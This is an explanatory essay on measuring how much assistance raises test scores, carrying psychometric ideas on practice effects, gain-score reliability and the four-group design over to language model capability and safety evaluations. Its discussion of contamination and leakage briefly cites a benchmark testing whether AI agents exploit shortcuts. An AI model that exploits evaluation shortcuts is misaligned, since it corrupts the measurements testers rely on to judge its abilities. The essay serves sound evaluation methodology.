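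*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive tests, with 134,436 participants, and found that scores rose on retesting by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about four points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) put the rise from the first test to the second at 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations across four meta-analyses, including the 2007 one. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 174 samples and found no more gains after the third test.

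Results from single studies can differ greatly from these averages. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about ten IQ points at each retest. The gains were largest for memory and smallest for creativity.

Practice effects of this size are a problem for dynamic testing, because the gains it reports are not much bigger. In a summary of earlier work, te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007) give gains of 0.25 standard deviations for practice and 0.5 to 0.7 for the training in a dynamic test. If both figures held for the same test, practice would account for a third to a half of the gain. Practice can also hide a decline, because a person whose memory is getting worse may score the same as before if she now knows the test. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008) complain in *Implications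 of short term retest effects for longitudinal change* that researchers on ageing often ignore practice effects.

Using new questions removes only part of the practice gain. In *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, Sommer and Arendasy (2025) report that people gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when they retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate form. But if the alternate form differs only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions. For example, someone who has worked out how long a train takes to travel 120 km at 60 km/h can use the same method to find how long a cyclist takes to travel 30 km at 15 km/h.

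*Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)*, a set of standards for testing people with multiple sclerosis, calls this task-specific learning. In its example, a person discovers that abstract figures are easier to remember if she names them, and she can do the same with new figures. Remembering the particular figures is item-specific learning, and changing the figures removes only this kind. Waiting for practice effects to vanish can take years. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) reports estimates from about two years to thirteen.

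Psychologists have proposed three kinds of cause for practice effects. Taking the test might improve the ability itself, in which case the second score is as valid as the first. It might remove obstacles such as anxiety or confusion about the rules, which would make the second score more valid. Or it might teach people tricks that work only on this test, such as ruling out wrong options instead of solving the problem, which would make the second score less valid. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* (Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling, 2019), people took a puzzle test seven times. Their scores rose most at the second sitting, when the effect of anxiety on their answers also fell markedly. Smaller gains continued up to the fourth sitting, by which time anxiety no longer seemed to be distorting the scores, so something else must have contributed.

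Most of the evidence Sommer and Arendasy reviewed suggests that people refine their strategies for a particular kind of question. Their gains do not seem to carry over to broader abilities.

### Separating the first test from the teaching

The simplest remedy is a control group that takes both tests without any teaching. If the taught children gain 20 points and the untaught ones gain 4, the difference of 16 is due to the teaching. But the teaching might not have worked as well without the first test. The taught children might have paid more attention to the lesson because they had found out from the test what they could not do.

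In 1949, Solomon introduced a design that addresses this by randomly assigning children to four groups. Two groups take both tests and two take only the final one, and one group in each pair receives the teaching (MRC CBU, *Solomon's four group design*). The scores here are invented.

| First test | Teaching | Average on final test |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60 |
| yes | no | 44 |
| no | yes | 50 |
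| no | no | 40 |

Children who had neither the first test nor the teaching score 40. The first test alone adds 4 points and the teaching alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, children who had both would score 54. They score 60, so the first test made the teaching more effective by

$$(60-44)-(50-40)=6 \text{ points}.$$

Researchers who ran only the groups in the top two rows would have concluded that the teaching added 16 points. That figure is right for children who have just taken a similar test, but too high for everyone else. Detecting this difference takes twice as many groups, which is probably one reason researchers seldom use the design.

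### What carries over to a model

A language model with fixed weights keeps no memory of a test unless the prompt contains a record of it. If the tester starts every run with a fresh context, the thousandth run differs from the first only by chance in how tokens are picked, so the practice effect seen in humans does not occur. The four-group design also becomes easy to carry out, because the tester can use identical copies of the model instead of groups of children who are alike only on average. She can reuse the same tasks with and without help, so she doesn't need two versions of the test that might differ in difficulty.

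This holds only as long as nothing else connects the two tests. The most obvious connection is a shared context. If a tester asks for a second attempt in the same conversation, the first attempt stays in the model's context, and a scaffold that keeps a file of notes can carry them from one run to the next. EvaLearn deliberately put earlier problems into the prompt to measure learning, but a notes file that the tester forgot to clear has the same effect. Sometimes the tester will want to keep the memory because users will have it too. Like the psychologist, she then needs two forms of the test, with half the copies of the model taking form A first and half taking form B first.

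The model's weights may also change between tests. An outside tester who uses a model through a company's interface cannot easily tell whether the company has updated it between two runs a month apart. If a second language model grades the answers, it may have changed too. Running the assisted and unassisted tests at the same time protects against both changes.

#### Test items in the training data

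A model's training can include the test questions, and the effect on the gain depends on which stage included them. If they were in the original training data, the unassisted score is too high, which leaves less room for assistance to raise it. If they were in the examples used for teaching, only the assisted score is too high, so the gain is exaggerated.

A search for copied text can miss other kinds of overlap besides reworded questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit shortcuts, cites earlier work on datasets derived from a benchmark without repeating its wording. Two items may also share a source, such as the same patient, without sharing a sentence. If one goes into the teaching set and the other into the test, the model may learn about the patient rather than about medicine.

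A more thorough check compares meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one for 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. These form nearly five million possible pairs, far too many to read. The check combined searches for identical passages and near-duplicates with a comparison of the tasks' meaning. It used each problem's full statement because a summary could drop the details that make two tasks alike. But a developer can run this check only on data it holds, and an outside tester rarely sees a model's original training data.

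#### Teaching items too much like the test

Teaching examples can also be so similar to the test that the model only has to follow a template, as with the train and the cyclist. But if the examples are very different from the test, a model may fail to improve because they gave it nothing useful to learn.

*GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience on business tasks, is designed to avoid both. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same fictional business. Its designers spread individual rules across the training tasks and recombine them in the test tasks. As a hypothetical example, one training task might involve a discount for large orders and another a surcharge for fast delivery, while a test task involves a large order that the customer wants quickly. No single training task shows the whole procedure, but together they contain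 every rule the model needs. The designers also record which parts of each test score depend on something in the training tasks, so a gain on the other parts would need a different explanation.

### An untaught second run

Even if the tester has prevented all of this, a second run will differ from the first by chance. In the example of 200 tasks, the model solved 36 of the 120 tasks it had failed before teaching, but some of those successes may be due to chance rather than the teaching. To check, the tester repeats the unassisted test on the untaught model.

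| Result of second run | After teaching | Without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 120 failed at first | 36 | 18 |
| Failed, out of 80 solved at first | 12 | 18 |
| Total solved, out of 200 | 104 | 80 |

Without teaching, 18 failed tasks become successes and 18 successes become failures, so the total stays the same. About half of the 36 apparent conversions are therefore what chance alone would produce. Teaching still raised the total by 24 tasks, through 18 extra conversions and 6 fewer losses. Unlike the misleading count of conversions, the net gain of 12 percentage points was a fair estimate, although a single control run is itself subject to chance.

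The control also lowers the estimate of how much the teaching increases the number of tasks solved at least once, which might be the figure that matters most for misuse. The model solved 116 tasks at least once with one unassisted and one assisted attempt, and 98 with two unassisted attempts. The teaching therefore adds 18 tasks rather than 36 when compared with a second unassisted attempt.

One mixture of tasks that would give these results, on average, is 44 that the model always solves, 84 that it never solves and 72 that it solves half the time. In the first run it solves the 44 and half of the 72, which makes 80. The 120 failures are then the 84 impossible tasks and 36 that merely came out badly. Of those 36, half come out well the next time. (In the earlier table, 84 tasks also stayed unsolved after teaching, but that is a coincidence.)

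This is regression to the mean. A group picked for its extreme scores will usually score closer to the average when measured again, because some members' scores were partly due to luck, which does not repeat reliably. For example, many children selected for extra lessons because they did badly on one test would have done better on the next test without them.

Regression is most misleading when a tester gives help only on the tasks the model failed, as testers may do because help can be expensive. In the example, the score on those tasks would rise from 0% to 30%. But the model gets 15% of them on a second unassisted run, so the help is worth 15 points. A tester who looked only at the tasks the model solved at first would make the opposite mistake. The score on those tasks falls from 100% to 85% after teaching, which looks like harm, but it falls to 77.5% without teaching.

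The same error can affect Cui and Sachan's middle zone, the problems that a model solves only with demonstrations. If the model's answers vary from run to run, it would have solved some of those problems without demonstrations on another try.

A tester can avoid the problem by running each task many times. If the model solves a task once in 20 unassisted attempts and 15 times in 20 after teaching, the conversion is convincing, but a rise from 9 to 11 is not. To study the hard tasks separately, she should pick them with one batch of runs and measure the model's starting score on them with another.

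Chance remains a problem even if the software always chooses the most probable token, because any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one, can alter whether the model passes a borderline task. Repeating the test without teaching will not reveal this, since the runs will be nearly identical. A fairer control is a prompt with added text of the same length and style that contains no help, much as a medical trial gives its control group a placebo.

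#### Choosing the best prompt

Prompt tuning leads to the same kind of error because the tester chooses the prompt that scored best. Suppose she tries 20 prompts on the 200 tasks, and each has a true score of 80 tasks, or 40%. If the mixture above is right, each prompt's result will typically miss 80 by about four tasks in either direction, and the best of the 20 results will be about 88 on average. She would report that better prompting had raised the score from 40% to 44%, but on new tasks the winning prompt would go back to 40%.

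BAITBENCH lists repeated use of the same held-out questions as one way test information leaks. Searching the training data would not reveal this leak, because the questions aren't there. The information enters through the tester, who uses what she learned from the questions to choose a prompt. Choosing a scaffold, a learning rate or the best of several saved copies of a model by its score on the final test leaks information in the same way. The leak is more serious if she reads the failed answers and rewrites the instructions to suit them, since she may end up writing hints for particular tasks. Through the tester, a first test can also affect teaching even when the model retains nothing from it.

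Exaggerated gains can lead a safety tester to underestimate a model, which she considers worse than overestimating it, if she uses the gains to judge her own methods. If her help seems to add 20 points but really adds 5, she will think she has searched hard for hidden capabilities, and she will be too confident that the model can't do the tasks it still fails.

### Training every model before the test

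People become more familiar with a test by taking it, but a model does not, because every run starts from the same weights. Unfamiliarity can therefore lower a model's score on every run, and by different amounts for different models. If one developer trained its model on thousands of multiple-choice questions and another used none, comparing the two models' scores on a multiple-choice test partly measures how much practice each has had with that format.

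Training on the test task, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call it in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, differs from having seen the test questions, and removing copied questions doesn't correct for it. Their solution, train-before-test, is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant examples before comparing them. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe the results of that paper and of a follow-up by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They report that after this fine-tuning, related benchmarks ranked models more consistently, and apparent differences between newer and older models disappeared.

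Suppose one model scores 50% and another 70%, and both score 75% after the same preparation. Most likely, the first model was less familiar with the task. If they had reached 55% and 75% instead, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for the difference between them.

#### Preparation without a training set

Suitable examples can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel point out that the official training data for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consist mostly of reading comprehension. The mathematics competition AIME has no official training set. The choice of examples also matters a great deal. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on the MATH500 problems varied by over 16%.

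Two stages of reinforcement learning replace the labelled examples. The first uses a single question with its answer, which shows the model what the task looks like. The second uses the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. If 14 attempts give the answer 12, ten give 15 and the rest are scattered, training makes 12 more likely, even if it is wrong.

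Model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, correlated at 0.58 before this preparation and 0.91 after it. The choice of the single labelled example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. For a very small model, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

Training a model on the test questions can inflate its scores. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, trained on 250 questions and tested on the other 250. Every model scored almost the same on both halves, and only slightly lower on the unseen half. This is good evidence that memorising particular questions did not inflate the scores, but the models may still have learned about this kind of question in general, since both halves come from the same test.

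#### Smaller gaps between base and fine-tuned models

Wang and Heckel then compared base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions of a base model with 7 billion weights scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. That lead almost vanished when every model received the same preparation.

| Test | Model | Published score (%) | After preparation (%) |
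|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | base | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| | fine-tuned (Oat-Zero-3B) | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | base | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| | fine-tuned (Oat-Zero-3B) | 14.7 | 12.5 |

A model that can reach 40% after so little instruction probably had some mathematical ability when it scored 0.6%. The gap narrowed mostly because the base model's score rose. But the fine-tuned model's score also fell, and the published scores come from other researchers' tests, which may have used different prompts and settings. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of preparation from that of any change in test conditions. A fairer comparison would use Wang and Heckel's own tests of each model before and after preparation.

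Models that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. They cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, which may even have held back models trained to reason at length.

#### What equal preparation may teach

On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, the smallest Gemma model scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, and rose to 42.3% after preparation. MedGemma, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. One labelled case cannot contain much medical knowledge, so the models must already have had most of what they used. The preparation could still have taught them something about the test, such as which diagnoses come up, which a doctor would not know about her next patient.

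Rewarding agreement among a model's answers can also make the model more reliable without adding any knowledge. If the model gets a question right in 14 of 32 attempts and no wrong answer is as common, training can push it towards getting that question right every time. A tester could get some of the same improvement by taking the model's most common answer before training. Comparing the trained model's score with the score for those answers would show how much more the training added.

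Training for agreement can also fail badly. When Wang and Heckel left out the labelled example, one small model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses to the medical cases. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent, but it scored 25%. Wang and Heckel also consider the method unsuitable for writing code, because correct programs can look quite different from one another, and they have not tried it on tasks that involve many steps of gathering information. Many tests of dangerous skills involve coding or this kind of information gathering.

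The same preparation can also help one model more than another. If two models know the same mathematics but one adapts faster to a new format, that one will score higher after a short course of training. Consistent rankings do not rule this out, because the faster learner would score higher on both benchmarks. Merely explaining how a test works has a negligible effect on people's scores, according to Sommer and Arendasy. The large gains in base models suggest that unfamiliarity with the test lowers their unassisted scores far more than it lowers an adult's.

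### A test with an untaught control

A tester can guard against most of these errors by dividing her tasks into three sets before she begins. She uses one set to try out prompts, tools and training settings, draws the teaching examples from another, and keeps the third sealed. All three should require the same skills, but tasks from the same source, such as one software project or one patient, belong in the same set. The sealed tasks should also combine the rules in new ways, since changing only names and numbers leaves the template the same.

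Next she fixes the prompt, the form of help, the number of attempts, the marking rules and the comparison she will report, and only then opens the final set. She runs identical copies of the model on it side by side in fresh contexts, some with the help and some without. If the help is a long prompt, another group of copies gets an equally long prompt with nothing useful in it. If the help is fine-tuning, the control might be the same amount of training on unrelated material in the same format, which would show how much of the gain comes from getting used to the format. The gain is the difference between the helped copies and the controls on the same tasks.

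Once a tester has opened the final set of tasks, she can use it only for trying things out. If she finds that the marking program rejected a valid form of answer, she should correct the error, and any task the model turns out to have solved still counts as evidence that it can do such tasks. But if she rewrites the prompt after reading the failures, she needs new tasks to measure how much the new prompt helps.

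## How reliable gain scores are

A tester can use an untaught control to avoid crediting her teaching with gains that came from somewhere else, but the measured gain is still inexact because it is the difference between two scores, both affected by chance. Psychologists usually judge such scores by their reliability, the share of the variance across test-takers that reflects real differences between them. At a reliability of 0.90, real differences account for 90% of the variance and error for the other 10%.

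### Why a difference is noisier than either score

Each score is the sum of a true score and an error. If $X = T_X + E_X$ is the score without help and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$ is the score with it, the gain is

$$D = Y - X = (T_Y - T_X) + (E_Y - E_X).$$

Subtracting the score before help from the score after it removes what the two true scores share, which is usually most of the difference between strong and weak test-takers. The errors in both scores remain. If these errors are independent, their variances add, because an unlucky score before the help and a lucky one after it both increase the gain.

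Suppose both tests have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and reliability $r$, and their scores correlate at $\rho$. The error variance is $(1-r)\sigma^2$ in each score and $2(1-r)\sigma^2$ in the gain. The total variance of the gain is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, so its reliability is

$$r_D = 1 - \frac{1-r}{1-\rho} = \frac{r-\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

If the two tests differ in reliability, $r$ is the average of their reliabilities. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80 give gains with a reliability of $0.10/0.20 = 0.50$. If the standard deviation of each test is 10 points, each score has an error variance of 10, while the gain has a total variance of 40, half of which is error.

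### The dispute over gain scores

The psychometrician Frederic Lord was an early critic of measuring gains by simply subtracting the first score from the second. In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) used a numerical example to show the method's inadequacies and derived a formula that estimates a student's true gain from both scores. In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) argued that gain scores are rarely useful, however researchers adjust them. They distinguished four uses for gain scores, which were measuring the outcome of an experiment, finding who learns fastest, selecting individuals for special treatment, and indicating a trait such as learning ability. They thought a gain score of any kind served only one of these uses well, and that researchers who ask about gains should usually ask a different question.

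Their verdict was influential, but others soon challenged it. According to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, a 1983 paper by David Rogosa and John Willett used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), traced much of the pessimism to the assumption that scores are equally spread out before and after teaching. When the two tests are equally reliable, this is the assumption that makes gains look worst. With standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ and reliabilities $r_X$ and $r_Y$, the general formula for independent errors is

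$$r_D = \frac{\sigma_X^2 r_X + \sigma_Y^2 r_Y - 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}.$$

If teaching raises the standard deviation from 10 to 20 and nothing else in the example changes, the reliability of the gain rises from 0.50 to 0.72. Language models' scores could easily spread out in this way. On a very hard test, most models score near zero without help, and the more capable ones may score well above the rest with it.

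Williams and Zimmerman also questioned the assumption that the errors in the two tests are independent. Some chance influences last long enough to affect both tests, so subtracting one score from the other removes part of the error too. If a tester gives a model the same tasks with and without help, a set of tasks that happens to suit the model will raise both scores.

Both sides accept the algebra and agree that gain scores can be unreliable, but they disagree about how often the conditions that make them unreliable occur. That frequency depends on the test-takers as well as the test, so a reliability figure from one group of models may not hold for another.

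### Reliability and precision

Suppose five models all gain exactly 12 points from the same help, and a tester measures each gain to within a tenth of a point. The measured gains differ only because of error, so their reliability is zero. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, discuss a similar case, which they credit to Linda Collins. They add that a single test also has zero reliability if everyone who takes it has the same true score.

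Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, pointed out that significance tests on gains can be most powerful when the gains have a reliability of zero. Reliability is zero when everyone's true gain is the same. The measured gains then cluster more tightly around the average, which makes it easier to tell that the average is above zero.

Reliability is how well scores separate test-takers, while precision is how narrowly a tester has estimated one score or gain. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018) argue in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores* that people still distrust change scores because they confuse change within a person with differences between people in how much they change.

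A tester who wants to rank models by how much they gain needs reliability. If one model gains 12 points and another gains 8, and each figure could be off by 6.6 points, she can't say which responds better to help. But if she wants to set an upper bound on one model's performance, she needs precision, and it doesn't matter whether other models would have gained the same amount. She can have precision even if she has tested only one model, in which case a reliability coefficient would be meaningless.

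Studies of language models sometimes report reliability as if it settled both questions. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, gave eight models 20 random draws of its questions and found an intraclass correlation of 0.949, meaning that about 95% of the variance in scores was consistent across the draws. The correlation would be lower for eight nearly identical models, even if the test measured each one just as precisely. Rankings are often less reliable than this. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered, then checked its own analysis and found that the full ranking was not reliable. Some of its other results depended on choices such as how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable.

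### The margin of error for 200 tasks

In the invented example, a model solved 80 of 200 tasks without help and 104 with it, a gain of 12 points. If the two runs had used separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} \approx 0.0495,$$

or 4.95 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9.7 points, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 21.7.

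However, both runs used the same tasks, and many tasks were easy both times or hard both times. A paired calculation takes advantage of this by giving each task a change of +1, −1 or 0. Here, 36 tasks changed from failed to solved, 12 changed from solved to failed, and 152 stayed the same. The average change is 0.12, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(36+12)/200 - 0.12^2}{200}} \approx 0.0336.$$

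The margin falls to about 6.6 points, for a range of 5.4 to 18.6. A tester using separate samples would need more than 400 tasks per run to get the same margin.

Pairing makes the gain slightly more precise in this case than the assisted score of 52%, which has a margin of 6.9 points. A difference is noisier than either score when their errors are independent, but here both runs share the largest source of error, the choice of tasks.

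#### Repeated runs

Running the same tasks more times would reduce the margin further, up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different attempts, from data noise, which arises because the test contains one set of questions rather than another equally good set. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise.

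In the earlier mixture of 200 tasks, the model solves each of 72 tasks half the time and its results on the rest never vary, so prediction noise contributes 0.09 to the variance of each unassisted result. If the assisted results vary just as much, prediction noise accounts for 0.18 of the paired variance of about 0.226. Ten runs with help and ten without would then cut the margin from 6.6 to about 3.5 points. More runs could not bring it below about 3 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks.

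Wang found that paired prediction noise was typically larger than paired data noise on real benchmarks too. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester treats their results as separate samples. Pairing the results reduces the required difference to 8 points, and pairing combined with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

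A tester who cares only about these 200 tasks can ignore data noise. Safety testers rarely can, because their tasks represent a much larger set of things that someone might try.

#### When the gain is not significant

Suppose a further hint adds only one point, with a margin of error of 6.6 points. The gain isn't statistically significant, but a true gain of seven points would also fit the result. To show that the hint adds little, the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as little, say less than five points, and then show that the whole range lies below that limit. Here the range extends to 7.6 points, which is too high. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets equivalence limits of this kind in advance. It also tests its method on two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be due to chance.

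These calculations use a normal approximation, which is less accurate when there are few tasks or when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 200 tasks, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites a position paper whose title warns against using the approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Variation outside the margin

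The margin of 6.6 points is also correct only if the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came from 20 software projects, with ten tasks each, a model that misunderstood one project might fail all ten of its tasks. With a correlation of 0.1 between score changes on tasks from the same project, the margin would grow to about 9.1 points. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) reports a similar problem in scores from 1,517 students, who were grouped by teacher and then by school district. When the analysis of district gains left out the teachers or the students, it underestimated the error and overstated the reliability.

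The margin also doesn't cover everything that might change if somebody repeated the experiment. The tester used one prompt, one set of teaching examples and one training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). Other sensible choices might have produced a different gain.

Scores can vary a good deal even when a test is repeated exactly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, 23 times with an unchanged set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks had succeeded or failed independently within each run, the standard deviation should have been at most about 4.7 points. An estimate from 23 runs is rough, but the excess may mean that something raised or lowered many results together. One possible cause is the grader, a language model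 that wrote new marking criteria for each run.

The grader can also alter individual results without changing the total much. When an AI judge graded the same responses again in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the overall score changed by only about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of prompts. A tester who wants to know which tasks a model gained or lost should therefore grade the same responses more than once.

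Changing the prompt can affect results far more than repeating a run. In *Review Arcade* (2026), language models scored research papers, and their average error had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across repeated runs with the same prompt, but up to about 0.25 across different prompts. Repeating one prompt many times would have given a precise estimate for that prompt without showing how much the results depended on it.

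Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the combined effect of such choices when language models act as graders. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones. If the same were true of the 200-task example, the margin would be between 14 and 22 points, and the tester could no longer be sure that the model had gained at all. The error in that example may be smaller, particularly if a program marks the answers. Messing also found that the usual 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the amount of data grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one prompt and one grader.

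The remedy is to vary these choices deliberately. Suppose the tester repeats the whole procedure with five teaching sets, each with its own training seed, and gets gains of 4, 9, 12, 14 and 21 points. The average is still 12, but the standard deviation is 6.3 points, about twice what prediction noise alone would produce under the earlier assumptions, so the teaching sets or seeds probably matter. The average shows how well this kind of teaching usually works, but a safety tester should pay more attention to the 21-point gain, because an attacker can also try several teaching sets and keep the best. The tester should also test that version again on new tasks.

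### Floors, ceilings and unequal points

A test that is too hard or too easy can also hide a gain. If a model goes from nowhere near a solution to finishing nine steps out of ten, a test that marks only the final result will give it zero both times. This is a floor effect, which also occurs in reading tests given to beginners. A model that starts at 95%, meanwhile, can gain at most five points, however much it improves. Either effect can make help look useless, but a floor effect is especially dangerous in a safety test because the tester may conclude that the model is far from having a skill it has almost acquired.

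Between these extremes, a point doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. A rise from 10% to 15% increases successes by half but removes only one failure in 18, while a rise from 90% to 95% hardly changes the number of successes but halves the failures. The changes are 0.46 and 0.75 in log odds, the scale Hu and Frank used for the demand gap. Lord (1957) argued in *Interpretation of Educational Test Scores* that researchers can still measure growth, provided they specify the scale on which their conclusions hold.

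The best scale depends on what someone would do with the skill. If they can try repeatedly and recognise success, raising the success rate from 10% to 15% cuts the average number of attempts from 10 to 6.7, while raising it from 90% to 95% barely reduces it. But if they need 20 independent steps to succeed in a row, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% increases their overall chance from 12% to 36%. At 10% or 15% per step, they have practically no chance.

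### Low starting scores and large gains

Measured gains tend to be larger for test-takers with low starting scores, even if everyone truly improves by the same amount. The gain is the assisted score minus the unassisted score, so bad luck on the unassisted test lowers the starting score and raises the gain equally. If both tests have a reliability of 0.90 and every model truly gains the same amount, measured gains will correlate with starting scores at about −0.22. Cronbach and Furby warned that selecting people by raw gain therefore gives a "spurious advantage" to those who scored low at first. The same regression to the mean misleads a tester who retests only failed tasks. Ceiling effects strengthen the negative correlation because strong models have less room to improve.

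There may also be a real link between initial ability and gain, and it can be positive or negative. Cronbach and Furby discuss studies of motor learning in which people with high cognitive ability seemed to improve fastest at first because they understood the instructions sooner. Later, only the others could still improve by understanding the task better. Language models could show the same pattern. A strong model that has already inferred the answer format gains nothing from an explanation of it, while a weaker model may gain a lot. The strong model might then gain more from worked examples that the weaker one can't follow. We would therefore learn little about which model learns better in general by comparing a single gain from each.

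### The best of many prompts

In the earlier search over 20 equally good prompts, the top-scoring prompt scored about 4 points too high on average. This bias grows with the number of prompts and with the noise in each score, which had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points in that example. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 5 prompts would score about 2.5 points too high and the best of 100 about 5.3. If the tester then subtracts an unassisted score measured with only one prompt, the gain is overstated by the full bias. Trying the same number of prompts in both conditions makes the comparison fairer.

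Real prompts do differ in quality, so the top-scoring prompt's lead is usually part real and part noise. Suppose the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, in addition to the 2.1 points of noise. The best of 20 will then score about 6.9 points above the average prompt. About 4.6 of those points are real and will carry over to a new run, while the other 2.3 will disappear. The fraction that carries over, two thirds, is the reliability of the prompt scores. Reliability is the right measure here because the tester is ranking prompts.

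Luck alone can produce a large lead. In the LiveMCPBench experiment, the best of the 23 identical runs scored 7.4 points above the average. A developer who published only that run would be reporting a real score, but others should not expect to reproduce it.

Even an inflated score can fall below the ceiling that a safety test is looking for, because a prompt the tester didn't try might beat it.

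### Alternatives to the simple gain

The easiest alternative is to report the assisted score. Cronbach and Furby saw no need for gain scores in experiments, since researchers can compare the final scores of taught and untaught groups directly. The assisted score is also more relevant to a safety ceiling. A model that scores 70% with or without help can do more harm than one that rises from 10% to 60%, though its gain is zero. The gain still helps show whether the help worked and whether the unassisted test missed something, so a tester should report both scores. Cronbach and Furby accept the difference between mean scores as the best estimate of the average effect on a group. Testing one model on 200 tasks is similar, with tasks in place of people.

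Another option is to adjust for the starting score. Lord (1962), in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change*, gave the example of weight gain. To find out what is associated with it, researchers should compare people who started at the same weight. A residual gain, which applies this idea, is the final score minus the score predicted from the starting score. Suppose the predicted final score for a group of models is 30 points plus 0.6 times the unassisted score. A model that rises from 40 to 52 then has a residual of −2, and one that rises from 20 to 45 has a residual of +3. The method identifies models that responded more than expected, but it needs enough models to make the prediction trustworthy. It also excludes any real improvement that was predictable from the starting score, which is why Cronbach and Furby deny that it is a corrected measure of gain.

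Lord's earlier formula estimates the true gain instead. In the example with a reliability of 0.50, it moves each measured gain halfway towards the average. If models gain 12 points on average and one gains 20, its estimated true gain is 16. This reduces error across many models, but it underestimates the gain of any model that really does respond unusually well to help, which is the kind safety testers most want to find.

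Latent-change models address the unequal size of points. In 1991, the psychologist Susan Embretson proposed one that separates a person's initial ability from the changes that follow. For two tests, with initial ability $\theta_1$, change $\theta_2$ and item difficulty $b$, the log odds of a correct answer are

$$\theta_1 - b \quad\text{before teaching,}\qquad \theta_1 + \theta_2 - b \quad\text{after it.}$$

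A change of 1 raises a 10% chance of success to 23%, a 50% chance to 73% and a 90% chance to 96%. These count as the same improvement in the model, although they are gains of 13, 23 and 6 percentage points. The model resembles the learning model that Dörfler and colleagues describe, except that the change happens between tests and not from item to item.

Gain scores on the better scale are still noisy. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* shows that subtracting two ability estimates removes the initial ability but leaves the errors of both. The measurement model also can't recover much from a test on which everyone scores zero, and it assumes that help makes every item easier by the same amount in log odds. If a hint solves ten tasks outright and does nothing for the rest, that assumption fails, and a single figure for the change describes neither group of tasks.

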